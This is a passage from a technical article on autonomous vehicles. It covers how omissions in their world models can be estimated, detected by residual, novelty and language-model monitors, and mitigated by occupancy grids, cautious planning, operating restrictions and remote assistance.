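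The experts identified new conditions in a little over half of the scenes from each of three tests: 33 of 62 for missed objects, 65 of 121 for occlusion (objects hidden behind others), and 13 of 23 for reflections. One condition was "cars loaded on a trailer", which involves a relation between objects. Another was "ground truth labeling errors", which is a fault in the data rather than a gap in a schema. The figures are counts of scenes, not distinct conditions, and according to the paper, the remaining scenes could still contain conditions that the experts did not recognise.

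### Estimating what nobody has seen

A team that has found ten omissions by asking questions doesn't know whether ten or a thousand remain. In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate something close to this, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing method uses the number of kinds of thing seen exactly once to estimate how often new kinds will turn up.

Suppose a log contains *n* independent encounters, each with one kind of phenomenon, and that kind *i* has probability *pᵢ*.

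1. The chance that kind *i* is missing from the whole log is (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ.
2. The average chance that the next encounter involves a kind missing from the log is therefore Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, added up over all kinds.
3. In a log with one more encounter, the chance that kind *i* appears exactly once is (*n* + 1)*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, because its single appearance could come in any of *n* + 1 places.
4. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in the longer log is the sum of these chances, (*n* + 1) Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ.
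5. Dividing this number by *n* + 1 gives the chance in step 2.

*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, states the same identity. In practice, designers have only the log of *n* encounters, so they use the simpler version given in *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015):

share of future encounters with unseen kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of encounters

If 60 kinds appear exactly once in 50,000 logged encounters, an estimated 60 ÷ 50,000, or 0.12%, of future encounters will involve an unseen kind. That is about one in 830. The reasoning is that an encounter removed at random from the log would be new to the rest of the log only if it was the sole example of its kind, which is true of 60 encounters in 50,000. A robotaxi company with half a million trips a week, and just one encounter per trip, would meet an unseen kind about 600 times a week.

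The simpler version is slightly too high on average, and chance could easily move the count of 60 by 15 in either direction. Real data can bring other errors. When *Forking* used a version of the estimate to predict how often a new word would follow a short sequence in text, the results were 0.86 to 0.94 times the measured rate.

A larger error can arise if the logged encounters differ from future ones. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently excluded rain and construction zones. Good-Turing could not have corrected for this, because it is valid only if future encounters come from the same mix as the logged ones.

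A single example may also be too little to train or test on, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) sets a minimum number of examples for each kind. It then uses the general Good-Turing formula to estimate how much of a system's future use will involve kinds below that minimum. If 40 other kinds appeared exactly twice in the log, kinds seen only once would account for about 2 × 40 ÷ 50,000, or 0.16%, of future encounters. Adding the unseen kinds brings the total to 0.28%. *Blind-Spot Mass* applies the idea to sensing devices rather than vehicles, and notes that few people have connected such estimates to the risks of deploying machine learning.

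### How much do driving data cover?

Driving studies more often start with a list of scenario types and measure how many of them the data contain. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) did this for 113,767 segments of simulated drives. The segments covered over 90% of the classes in a scheme about pedestrians but only 26% of those in the full scheme, which left 3,702 classes unseen. Measured coverage of the same drives can therefore vary widely with how finely researchers divide the scenarios.

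Designers can also estimate how much data they need to cover every category of traffic scenario. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the coupon collector's problem, which in its classic version is to work out how many packets of cereal someone must buy to collect every toy. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues used software to sort recordings of German motorways into categories, then added an imaginary unknown category with a chosen probability. They simulated how many scenarios a data set would need for a 95% chance of containing every category, including the imaginary one.

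| Probability of the unknown category | 64 known categories | 128 known categories | 253 known categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

A simple calculation gives figures close to most of these. To have a 95% chance of meeting a category of probability *p* at least once, designers need about 3 ÷ *p* scenarios, which is 3,000, 30,000 or 300,000 for the three rows. The figures in the top row rise steeply because the known categories must also appear, and a finer division makes some of them very rare.

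The training set had 9,841 scenarios, enough for only one of the nine combinations. Roßberg and colleagues had also balanced it to contain about equal numbers of scenarios in which the car stayed in lane, moved left and moved right, so the category frequencies differ from those on a real motorway. They describe their results as approximations because they ran 100,000 simulations per case, although their formula required trillions.

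They object to methods that describe scenarios with predefined tags, because these methods can't detect a scenario the tags don't cover. Their own method avoids hand-written tags but has a similar limit, because the software that forms the categories receives only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles over three seconds. The software would put a lorry with loose planks in the same category as one with a secure load if both moved the same way.

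### Koopman's heavy tail

Even with a good list of kinds, test driving may miss most of the danger. Koopman (2018) illustrates this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* with two imaginary worlds. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix whatever they find.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
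| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Result of a billion test miles | Each kind appears about ten times | About 1% of kinds appear |
| Benefit of the fixes | With luck, developers fix every fault | A surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million |

The second world has a heavy tail, which means that rare kinds are so numerous that together they account for much of the risk.

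Developers could use Good-Turing to tell which world they are in. In the first world, hardly any kind would appear exactly once in a billion miles, so the estimate for unseen kinds would be close to zero. In the second, about 990 kinds would appear exactly once, giving an estimate of one surprise of an unseen kind every 1.01 million miles, which agrees with Koopman's figure. But developers could not learn from the estimate what the remaining 99,000 kinds are.

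Nobody has shown that real roads resemble the second world. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he wrote only that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it. In his later essay on edge cases, he expects a heavy tail and doubts that companies will solve the problem through training in the foreseeable future. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that a power law, a curve that can have a heavy tail, fitted driving data from several continents, including rare safety-critical events. This is only indirect support, because the study measured how vehicles behave, not how many kinds of phenomena they encounter.

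Even if surprises have a heavy tail, designers might not need to add a new field for each one. For example, the relation "is towed by" covers a pickup facing backwards, a broken-down bus and a boat on a trailer, even if engineers log them as separate kinds. In the blog post, Koopman similarly expects that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. He also accepts in the essay that companies only need to find enough edge cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable.

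### What a log can't reveal

Designers can count only the types of event that someone has already named. *SCOUT* (2025), for example, bases its account of coverage partly on a list of conflict types, such as running off the road or nearly hitting the car in front, from a large American study of everyday driving. A vehicle could encounter every type on that list many times without providing any evidence about types missing from it.

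A log of objects can miss a new kind of situation when every object in it is familiar. In one of Koopman's examples, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. In another, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole. A vehicle should stop for both, but at the ordinary sign it can go once the pedestrian has crossed, while at the roadworks it has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. If the log records both scenes only as "pedestrian", "pole" and "stop sign", it treats them as the same kind, and the second doesn't add to the number of kinds seen once. A Good-Turing estimate can therefore be low either because the fleet has driven a great deal or because its list of kinds is crude.

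As with the block and the bag, people can't tell the two signs apart in a log stored only in the old schema. If the company kept raw camera and laser scanner recordings, people can relabel old drives using the new name, count how often the new kind occurred and repeat the Good-Turing calculation with a better list.

Recordings can also help designers find properties and relations they haven't yet named. A company could show footage to people who have never seen the schema and ask them to describe, in their own words, everything a driver should take into account. Any object, property or relation they mention that the schema can't represent is a candidate for adding. At a minute per encounter, describing 50,000 encounters would take one person about 830 hours, so most companies would probably use a sample. The sample should be random, because footage saved only after hard braking or a software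 warning would leave out the times when the vehicle drove past something it couldn't represent and neither event occurred.

Even raw data contain only what the sensors measured. When Scholtes and colleagues applied their six layers to drone footage of a real junction, they could list the markings, street lamps, vehicles and pedestrians, but had difficulty describing the environmental conditions fully or recovering digital information. Describing mobile network coverage, for example, would have required separate data or measurements. The buildings in the footage were blurred for privacy, so a property that depended on them might have been lost before anyone looked for it.

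## How can a vehicle notice that its model lacks something?

Some omissions will probably remain in the schema when the vehicle starts carrying passengers, however carefully designers search for them. The vehicle can't check a field that doesn't exist, so any warning has to come from indirect signs. An object may move in a way the model did not predict, or a camera image may differ from anything in the training data. A second program with broader knowledge may classify the scene as odd, or a person may step in and correct the vehicle.

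Monitors that look for these signs differ from those that check the vehicle's own condition. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) reviews software that tracks whether a vehicle's components and driving functions still perform well enough for the trip. If the schema has no field for rigidity, those components and functions can all work perfectly while the vehicle drives towards a concrete block.

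### When an object moves differently from its prediction

A tracker predicts where each object will be at the next measurement. The residual is the difference between that prediction and the actual measurement. To judge whether a residual is unusually large, engineers divide it by its standard deviation (its typical size when the model is right) and square the result.

Suppose a point on a tracked car turns up 1.2 m from its predicted position, and the standard deviation is 0.3 m:

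(1.2 ÷ 0.3)² = 16

If the model is right and its errors follow a normal distribution, this number exceeds 10.83 in only one test in 1,000. A value of 16 is above this 99.9% limit, so it is evidence that the model is wrong.

But one in 1,000 is a high rate for a vehicle that tests constantly. With 20 objects and ten tests of each per second, it performs 720,000 tests an hour, and about 720 of them will exceed the limit by chance. If the tests are independent, a false alarm occurs about every five seconds. Consecutive tests of the same object tend to have similar errors, however, so the 720 results would be grouped into fewer, longer alarms.

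Designers can raise the limit to reduce false alarms, but the vehicle then misses more gaps in its model. A limit of about 23 would give one false alarm an hour. This corresponds to a residual of 1.45 m, so the car in the example would no longer trigger an alarm. One false alarm in 1,000 hours would require a limit of about 37, which corresponds to a residual of 1.8 m.

These figures also assume that errors follow one normal distribution, which they don't. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) studied the errors of two prediction programs on three sets of driving data. The errors fell into a low group and a high group, with 6% to 42% of them in the high group. In their example of a trip from a busy city centre to an airport, a limit low enough to be useful on the motorway would cause constant alarms in the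 city. Their monitor therefore estimates which group the current errors belong to and adjusts its limit.

Their monitor also adds up evidence over time, using a method from 1954 called CUSUM (cumulative sum). Let f(e) be the probability of an error e in familiar conditions, and g(e) its probability in unfamiliar ones. At each step, the monitor updates a running total S:

new S = max(0, old S + ln(g(e) ÷ f(e)))

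The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a set limit, so errors that each look like noise can together trigger it. For example, if the model treats a person walking at 1.4 metres per second as stationary, she moves only 0.14 m between updates, less than half the standard deviation of 0.3 m. After one second, she is 1.4 m from where the first prediction placed her. Uber's software in Tempe at times treated Elaine Herzberg as stationary while it tracked her across the road, so a monitor could have compared the software's predictions with her tracked positions.

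### How well the newest residual monitor works

The formula needs g, the pattern of errors in unfamiliar conditions, which designers can hardly know for an omission they haven't thought of. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, describe a monitor that does without it:

1. Pair each prediction error with the one before it.
2. After every 50 time steps, measure how far the pattern of pairs differs from the pattern in familiar driving.
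3. Subtract an allowance for normal variation and add the result to a running total that can't fall below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a set limit.

Using pairs lets the monitor detect a change in how often the errors switch between low and high, even if their sizes stay the same.

Guo and Su tested the monitor on recordings of American highways, streets in Boston and Singapore, and dense traffic in Beijing. They altered the data by shifting the recorded paths of vehicles by up to 1 m, and by about 0.5 m on average, which raised the average prediction error from 1.17 m to 2.89 m. The table compares the false-alarm rates of the monitors when each was set to catch 95% of the altered data.

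| Recordings | 2026 monitor | Guo and Su's earlier monitor |
|---|---|---|
| American highways | 24% | 36% |
| Boston and Singapore | 31% | 43% |
| Beijing | 39% | 51% |

The new monitor is clearly better, but a vehicle could not respond to alarms on a quarter of its normal highway driving. Guo and Su also report that it detected changes 15% to 35% sooner than other monitors with the same average time between false alarms. They don't give a unit for that time, so readers can't convert it into false alarms per hour. A monitor of this kind can also score a forecast only after the object has moved, so it can't fully score a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed.

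The altered paths stand in for effects such as snow or an emergency vehicle cutting in. None comes from a real omission, so the results don't show how often the monitor would reveal one. A more basic problem is that the monitor checks for changes from familiar driving, while an omission has been in the schema from the start. If the familiar recordings include towed vehicles that the software predicted badly, the monitor will treat those errors as normal.

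### Waymo's measures of surprise

Three Waymo researchers took a different approach. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023), they adapt measures of surprise from cognitive science to road traffic. One of their new measures, Residual Information, compares the probability of what happened with the probability of the most likely outcome:

surprise = ln(highest predicted probability density ÷ density at the observed position)

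For a single normal distribution, this measure is half the squared residual from the earlier test. The car that turned up 1.2 m away would score 8, so its observed position was about 3,000 times less likely than its predicted one. Unlike the earlier test, the measure also works when the model predicts several possible paths. If a car may go straight on or turn right, neither choice should count as a surprise, although both paths are far from their average.

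Their other new measure, Antithesis, compares an older and a newer prediction about the same future moment. It counts only outcomes that used to be unlikely and have become more likely. When a driver brakes hard, the predicted position changes before the car's current position has changed much, so Antithesis can react early. Outcomes that fit existing expectations don't score highly. For example, a car on a motorway with its indicator flashing may change lanes, or its driver may have forgotten the indicator, and Antithesis would be low in either case.

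Surprising events could reveal an omission in a vehicle's model. For example, Autoware's object message has no field for indicators, so software that predicts only from this message could assign a low probability to a lane change that the driver had signalled. Engineers who reviewed footage of such lane changes would soon notice the flashing indicators.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated their measures on two events they chose from Waymo's recordings, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn. They don't report how many other events the measures would miss or flag needlessly. They also point out that a vehicle would need to filter out irrelevant surprises, such as a pedestrian behaving unexpectedly in a nearby park. Vague predictions cause the opposite problem, because if a model gives every outcome a similar probability, nothing that happens will score as very surprising.

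Residual tests and measures of surprise are well suited to detecting a towed pickup, because it keeps moving in a direction that doesn't match its orientation. But many omissions don't affect movement. Cones that close a lane and concrete blocks stay still, and two people carrying a pane of glass can walk at a steady pace. In these cases the prediction is correct, so the residual is close to zero.

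### When an image looks unfamiliar

A novelty detector can react to stationary things, because it compares what the vehicle senses with what it has sensed before. Typically, a neural network converts an image into a long list of numbers, and the detector measures how far this list is from the lists produced during ordinary driving. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, extends the squared residual to many numbers at once. Another method, SCOD, estimates the uncertainty in an object detector's output. Designers then choose a limit for the distance or uncertainty that, say, 5% of ordinary images exceed.

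This approach is most promising for detecting a missing class. If the training data contain no horses, an image of a horse and rider may well score as unfamiliar. A missing relation is harder to detect, because every object in the scene can be familiar.

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) discusses two real examples from Tesla cars. In one, a truck was carrying inactive traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of lights passing through the car. In the other, a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard made the car brake needlessly. The objects on the truck were traffic lights, so the object detector had made no mistake that a novelty detector could catch. Elhafsi and colleagues add that a common set of training images does not distinguish working traffic lights from those a driver should ignore.

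They recreated such scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and compared the two novelty detectors with a monitor based on a language model. The first three rows of the table show the share of odd scenes that each monitor detected. The last row shows each monitor's false-alarm rate during the parts of the same drives when nothing odd was in view.

| Scene | Number of cases | SCOD | Mahalanobis distance | Language model |
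|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a stop sign on a billboard or poster | 16 | 13% | 31% | 94% |
| Traffic light carried by a truck | 19 | 63% | 47% | 84% |
| Strange object, such as an elephant or a boat | 15 | 7% | 67% | 100% |
| False alarms | – | 9% | 37% | 12% |

SCOD's result for traffic lights probably overstates its performance. The simulated truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, which the object detector often failed to recognise, so SCOD may have reacted to the truck rather than to its cargo. The strange objects also looked like cartoons, which may have improved the results for the Mahalanobis distance.

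Novelty detectors can also react to things that don't matter, such as an unfamiliar street. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, tested a detector that compared new images with stored ones using CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. It found 86% of the odd scenes with a false-alarm rate of 5%. But the stored images included ordinary views from the same routes. When Sinha and colleagues removed the stored images of the routes that contained odd objects, false alarms rose to 57%.

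### Checking a scene with a language model

Large language models have learned from a vast amount of text, so they may associate a traffic light on a truck with cargo even if no driving data set includes such a scene. Elhafsi and colleagues tested a monitor that used such a model twice a second. An object detector turned the camera image into a written list of objects and their surroundings, such as "near the road". The language model then worked through the list step by step and reported whether anything could confuse the vehicle.

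The monitor detected 92% of the odd scenes, but the scoring was generous. Elhafsi and colleagues counted a scene as detected if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the odd object was in view, but counted false alarms per observation. At two observations a second, a monitor that raised alarms at random on 12% of observations would be credited with detecting 72% of objects that stayed in view for five seconds.

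The monitor also raised many false alarms, flagging 22% of ordinary observations across all the drives and 46% of those from ordinary drives past traffic lights. At the overall rate, a car would have almost 1,600 false alarms an hour, although ordinary roads would often be less demanding than these tests. Many of the errors began with the object detector, which sometimes mistook a real stop sign for a picture on a billboard. When Elhafsi and colleagues replaced the detector's descriptions with correct ones, the monitor detected every odd scene and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

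The written descriptions also limited the monitor. Elhafsi and colleagues had listed in advance the objects and phrases that the object detector could use, so the monitor had a fixed schema too. If no phrase on the list could express that two people were carrying something between them, the language model would not receive that information.

Response time is also a problem. When Sinha and colleagues queried GPT-4 over the internet and asked it to reason step by step, an answer took 19 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 260 metres. They therefore split the work between a fast monitor and a slow one.

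The fast monitor converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored descriptions of ordinary driving. This is novelty detection again, but a phrase such as "traffic light on a truck" can now make a scene unfamiliar even if both objects are common. In CARLA, the best version found 95% of odd scenes with a false-alarm rate of 5%. However, Sinha and colleagues gave it correct lists of objects. The comparison took about a third of a second on a small onboard computer.

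An alarm from the fast monitor starts the slow one, in which a language model classifies the unusual thing as dangerous or harmless. Sinha and colleagues tested this step with written scenes for an air taxi. GPT-4 selected a safe fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. While the slow monitor runs, the planner keeps safe fallbacks available, as described in the next section.

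### Models that use the video directly

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so they don't need a separate program to describe the scene. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) calls it unreliable to simply ask such a model whether a scene is odd, and proposes a structured series of questions instead. People check the answers, which are then used to train a smaller model.

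Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, concentrated on speed. They compressed a model with seven billion parameters by storing its numbers in fewer bits, which reduced the time per check to about half a second, roughly 50 times faster than the uncompressed version on the same hardware. But with another compressed format, the model detected only 10.6% of the anomalies.

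A monitor can also check the vehicle's action instead of the scene. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model takes a short video that ends before the vehicle's decisive action and predicts whether a good driver would continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the vehicle did. This suits omissions from the world model, since an unusual scene matters only if it leads to a wrong action.

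Adejumo and colleagues tested the method on 235 computer-generated clips from 15 families of scenarios. The monitor detected 77% of the 110 clips with a wrong action and raised false alarms on 12% of the 125 clips with a correct one. The same model detected only 54% of wrong actions when it judged each clip in a single step, although it raised fewer false alarms (7%).

About half of the test clips contained a wrong action, but the share would be far lower on a real road. If it were one clip in 1,000, the monitor would raise about 155 false alarms for each correct one.

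In a second version, people marked the moment of decision in each clip. This version detected 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as driving over a fire hose. Failures to react are usually more dangerous than needless reactions. A typical check took 47 seconds on a data-centre processor, and the method can assess an action only after the vehicle has taken it, so it is better suited to reviewing recordings than to preventing a crash.

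None of these models can identify a fact that leaves no evidence in its input. If a passing lorry hides a police officer, the junction looks ordinary, and a monitor that examines only the latest image has no basis for raising an alarm. Semantic monitors are also a poor substitute for checks on perception. In tests by Elhafsi and colleagues, their language model caught only 9% of the object detector's errors, while SCOD caught 80% with a similar rate of false alarms.

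### When a person corrects the vehicle

A human driver may react to something missing from the schema without naming it. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses such reactions to find missing features. In its example, a driving program learned in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The program's description of a road is the same with or without an ambulance, so it keeps driving when it should pull over.

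Ramakrishnan and colleagues call an internal state a blind spot if the program's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that produces that state. This is aliasing that leads to a mistake. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect feedback from someone who can perceive the missing feature. This person either corrects the program as it acts or demonstrates the task.
2. Combine the feedback for each internal state, and estimate how reliable it is.
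3. Train a classifier to predict which other states are blind spots, giving extra weight to the rare examples.
4. Set a threshold above which the program asks for help.

Although one correction is enough to show that a state is a blind spot, uneventful encounters can't prove that it is safe, however many there are. If one in 200 small stationary objects is a concrete block, a vehicle that encounters 100 such objects still has a 61% chance of meeting no concrete blocks.

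Another weakness of demonstrations is that a skilled person avoids the situations in which the program would fail. A good driver moves over well before a closed lane, so a recording of the drive contains no example of a car about to pass between the cones. Corrections are more informative because people intervene only once the program is close to a mistake.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple computer games, with software in place of the human adviser. In a version of Flappy Bird, the program could not perceive what the pipes were made of, although it had to fly low for some of them. It scored −316 if it never asked for help and +13 if it always did. After learning only from corrections of serious mistakes, it asked for help 14% of the time and scored −125. That was much better than never asking, but it still made many serious mistakes.

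The method assumes that blind spots are related to features the program already has. An ambulance may be larger than most cars, for instance, so the program could learn to ask for help near large vehicles. The program has no such clue when its records of a block and a bag are identical. A robotaxi also has no driver to correct it, so the feedback would have to come from test drives or remote staff.

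### Omissions that leave no trace until harm

All four kinds of monitor can miss something the vehicle's model lacks if nothing moves unexpectedly, every object looks familiar, a language model flags nothing as odd and no person intervenes. The table applies this to earlier examples, with entries inferred from how the monitors work, not from tests.

| Missing from the schema | Possible warning | How the warning could fail |
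|---|---|---|
| "Is towed by" | The pickup repeatedly moves in an unpredicted direction | The tow truck is stationary until the vehicle is beside it |
| Rigidity | A test driver brakes for a block | Every such object on the test drives was a bag |
| "These cones close this lane" | A vision-language model predicts that a good driver would move over | The model does not connect the cones with the lane |
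| "These two people are carrying something" | A camera image shows the glass | The glass is almost invisible, and both people walk steadily |

Sometimes the first large residual occurs during the accident. If a vehicle treats a horse and rider as a cyclist and overtakes too closely, the horse may keep walking at a steady pace, as the vehicle predicted, and then bolt.

Needless caution can be even harder to notice. A car that brakes for every empty bag correctly predicts that the bag will stay still. The bag looks like thousands of others, and a passenger may conclude that the car is careful. Someone would have to ask whether the stop was necessary to discover the omission, as Adejumo and colleagues do when they compare the vehicle's action with a good driver's.

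### Noticing a misfit and knowing what is missing

A monitor's alarm doesn't identify its cause. A squared residual of 16 could mean that a car is being towed or sliding on ice, that a sensor is misaligned, or that the driver has changed their mind. These causes call for different responses, and only some of them involve something missing from the model.

Repeated alarms narrow down the possible causes. If large residuals occur with every kind of object, a sensor fault is likely. If they occur mainly with vehicles that face the wrong way, engineers have a reason to examine the recordings of those vehicles. The engineers still have to recognise the tow bar themselves, because the residual contains only a distance and a direction.

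A language model can come closer to identifying what is missing. In one test by Adejumo and colleagues, the model identified a stop sign as a picture on a billboard and recommended that the car continue. Engineers could infer that the schema needs a way to distinguish real signs from pictures of them. But the model's explanation may be wrong, and a planner that reads only fixed fields cannot use a written explanation even when it is correct. Until engineers add a suitable field, the vehicle can respond only with general caution.

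## What can a vehicle do safely when its model does not fit?

A vehicle can take precautions that don't require anyone to know what its model lacks. Some of these precautions operate all the time. Others start only after a monitor raises an alarm or the planner finds no acceptable action, so they don't help with an omission from the model that causes neither.

### Recording filled space without naming it

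An occupancy representation divides the space around the vehicle into cells and estimates whether anything fills each one. The cells can be squares on the ground, as in Autoware's grid of free, occupied and unseen areas, or small cubes (voxels), which also record height.

The software can use measurements alone to update the odds that a cell is filled. Suppose a laser return is four times as likely from a filled cell as from an empty one. Three independent returns then raise the odds from even to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. The calculation doesn't use object classes, so it works for a car, a horse or something nobody has labelled.

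An occupancy grid preserves physical facts that a list of objects can lose. If a ladder sticks out over a trailer's tailboard, it fills some voxels behind the trailer, and the vehicle can avoid them even if its model has no field for ladders. But a concrete block and an empty bag both fill voxels, so a planner that never drives into a filled voxel would avoid the block and also brake needlessly for the bag.

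An occupancy grid doesn't record relations, intentions or rules. A tow bar may appear as a few filled cells between a car and its trailer, but the grid doesn't show that the two will move together. It also doesn't show that a pedestrian is about to cross. It marks the gap between two cones as free space, and does the same for the junction in front of a police officer with a raised hand. Occupancy alone therefore probably couldn't have kept Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes in 2026.

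Many recent systems use neural networks to predict occupancy from sensor data, but they often also predict a class for each voxel, which brings back the fixed list of classes. According to *LOC* (2025), training on a closed set of classes limits a network's ability to cover everything it might encounter. *OccAny* (2026) notes that existing methods rely on labelled data from similar surroundings and on exact knowledge of how the sensors are mounted, which limits their use elsewhere.

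*Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network could flag voxels belonging to unknown objects. The network scored 65.5% on AuROC, the chance that a random unknown voxel gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. *ProOOD* (2026) links the difficulty to overconfidence and proposes better training on rare classes as part of the solution. A grid filled directly from laser returns avoids this weakness, but a clean pane of glass may produce very few returns.

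### Leaving room to stop

An occupancy grid records where an object is now, but the vehicle also needs a limit on where that object could go next. Set-based planning calculates every position the object could reach, given a maximum speed or acceleration, and keeps the vehicle out of all of them.

The simplest case is an object straight ahead. Let *v* be the vehicle's speed, *t* its reaction time, *a* its braking rate and *u* the highest speed at which the object could approach:

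clear distance needed = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a* + *u*(*t* + *v* ÷ *a*)

At 13.4 m/s (30 mph), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the vehicle travels 6.7 m before it starts to brake and another 15.0 m while braking, so it stops after about 21.7 m and 2.7 s. An object approaching at 2 m/s covers about 5.5 m in that time, so the vehicle needs roughly 27 m to stop before they meet.

| Vehicle's speed | Distance to stop | Added by an object approaching at 2 m/s | Clear distance needed |
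|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m/s (10 mph) | 3.9 m | 2.5 m | 6 m |
| 9 m/s (20 mph) | 11.3 m | 4.0 m | 15 m |
| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 21.7 m | 5.5 m | 27 m |
| 29.1 m/s (65 mph) | 85.1 m | 10.7 m | 96 m |

The formula has no term for the object's class, but someone has to choose *u*, the limit on the object's approach speed, and the right choice depends on the class. At 30 mph, a limit of 2 m/s, a fast walk, adds 5.5 m. A cyclist approaching at 7 m/s would add 19 m, and an oncoming car at the vehicle's own speed would add 37 m. If the object's class is unknown, only the highest of these limits is safe. Uber's software in Tempe in effect set the limit at zero for "other" objects.

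Worst-case bounds can also cover things that the sensors can't detect. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) describes an earlier method that accounts for road users hidden behind obstacles. A vehicle approaching heavy smoke could use the same idea even if its model has no field for smoke. It would only need to record that the area behind the smoke is unseen, assume that a person might walk out of it, and drive slowly enough to stop.

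Nearly every street is full of things that could move into the vehicle's path. Suppose a pedestrian stands on the pavement, 1.5 m from that path. Moving at 2 m/s, she could reach it in 0.75 s. The vehicle takes 0.5 s to react, which leaves 0.25 s for braking, so to be certain of stopping in time it could go no faster than 1.5 m/s. Along a busy pavement, it would have to drive at walking pace the whole way.

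*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) explains that set-based methods combine all possible manoeuvres into one region, however unlikely some of them are. The vehicle may then freeze or find no feasible plan. Marko and colleagues warn that excessive caution can itself reduce safety. For example, sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. If a driver follows 15 m behind at 13.4 m/s and takes 1.5 s to react, she travels 20 m before she brakes. Unless she then brakes harder than the vehicle in front, she will hit it.

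Designers can shrink the region by assuming that people obey traffic rules, but it might then exclude someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk, as the woman in Tempe did. They can also limit the probability of a collision instead of ruling one out. This reduces needless caution, but the required clearance still grows with uncertainty and can exceed the width of a narrow road. The probabilities also come from the vehicle's predictions, which are unreliable where the model is incomplete.

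### Slowing down after an alarm

A vehicle that can't drive everywhere at walking pace can still slow down when a monitor raises an alarm. Slowing from 13.4 m/s to 4.5 m/s reduces the clear distance in the table from 27 m to 6 m and gives the sensors more time to collect evidence. But slowing down does little against a danger that doesn't depend mainly on speed. For example, the Waymo that slowed for floodwater in San Antonio still drove into it.

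Marko and colleagues call for graceful degradation, in which a vehicle outside its tested conditions runs only a safe minimum of functions and returns to full operation once the cause has passed. The return is important because today's monitors raise so many false alarms that a vehicle that stopped for good at each one would rarely complete a trip.

According to Nolte and colleagues, a vehicle should be able to respond at two levels. It can change its tactical decisions, perhaps by not overtaking, but these changes can take seconds to have an effect, so it may also need a separate, much faster fallback layer for critical errors. Sinha and colleagues instead handle delay by having the planner choose only movements from which the vehicle can still reach its fallbacks, for as long as their slow language model is examining something unusual. On a road, that might mean staying in the lane beside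 the hard shoulder until the model has finished.

### Keeping vehicles away

Companies can also restrict where and when their vehicles drive, so that the vehicle doesn't have to detect the problem itself. Waymo paused all service in San Francisco at 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026 because storms were coming (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Its cars had contributed to traffic jams during flooding there the week before.

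A restriction helps with conditions that a map or forecast can identify in advance, such as freeways or heavy rain. It does not help with events that neither can predict, such as two people carrying a pane of glass across the road. A restriction also protects people only while it is in force. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after the company lifted its own freeway restriction in June 2026. California's later freeway ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

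### Remote help and the minimal risk condition

When the software can't settle a question, a robotaxi can send it to remote staff. At Waymo, they usually give guidance while the car drives itself. A person looking at the camera images can recognise a tow bar or an officer's gesture even if the schema has no field for it. But the vehicle has to send the request, and the answer has to take a form that its software can use. Remote staff also can't help with a danger 2.7 seconds away, so this protection suits vehicles that are already slow or stationary.

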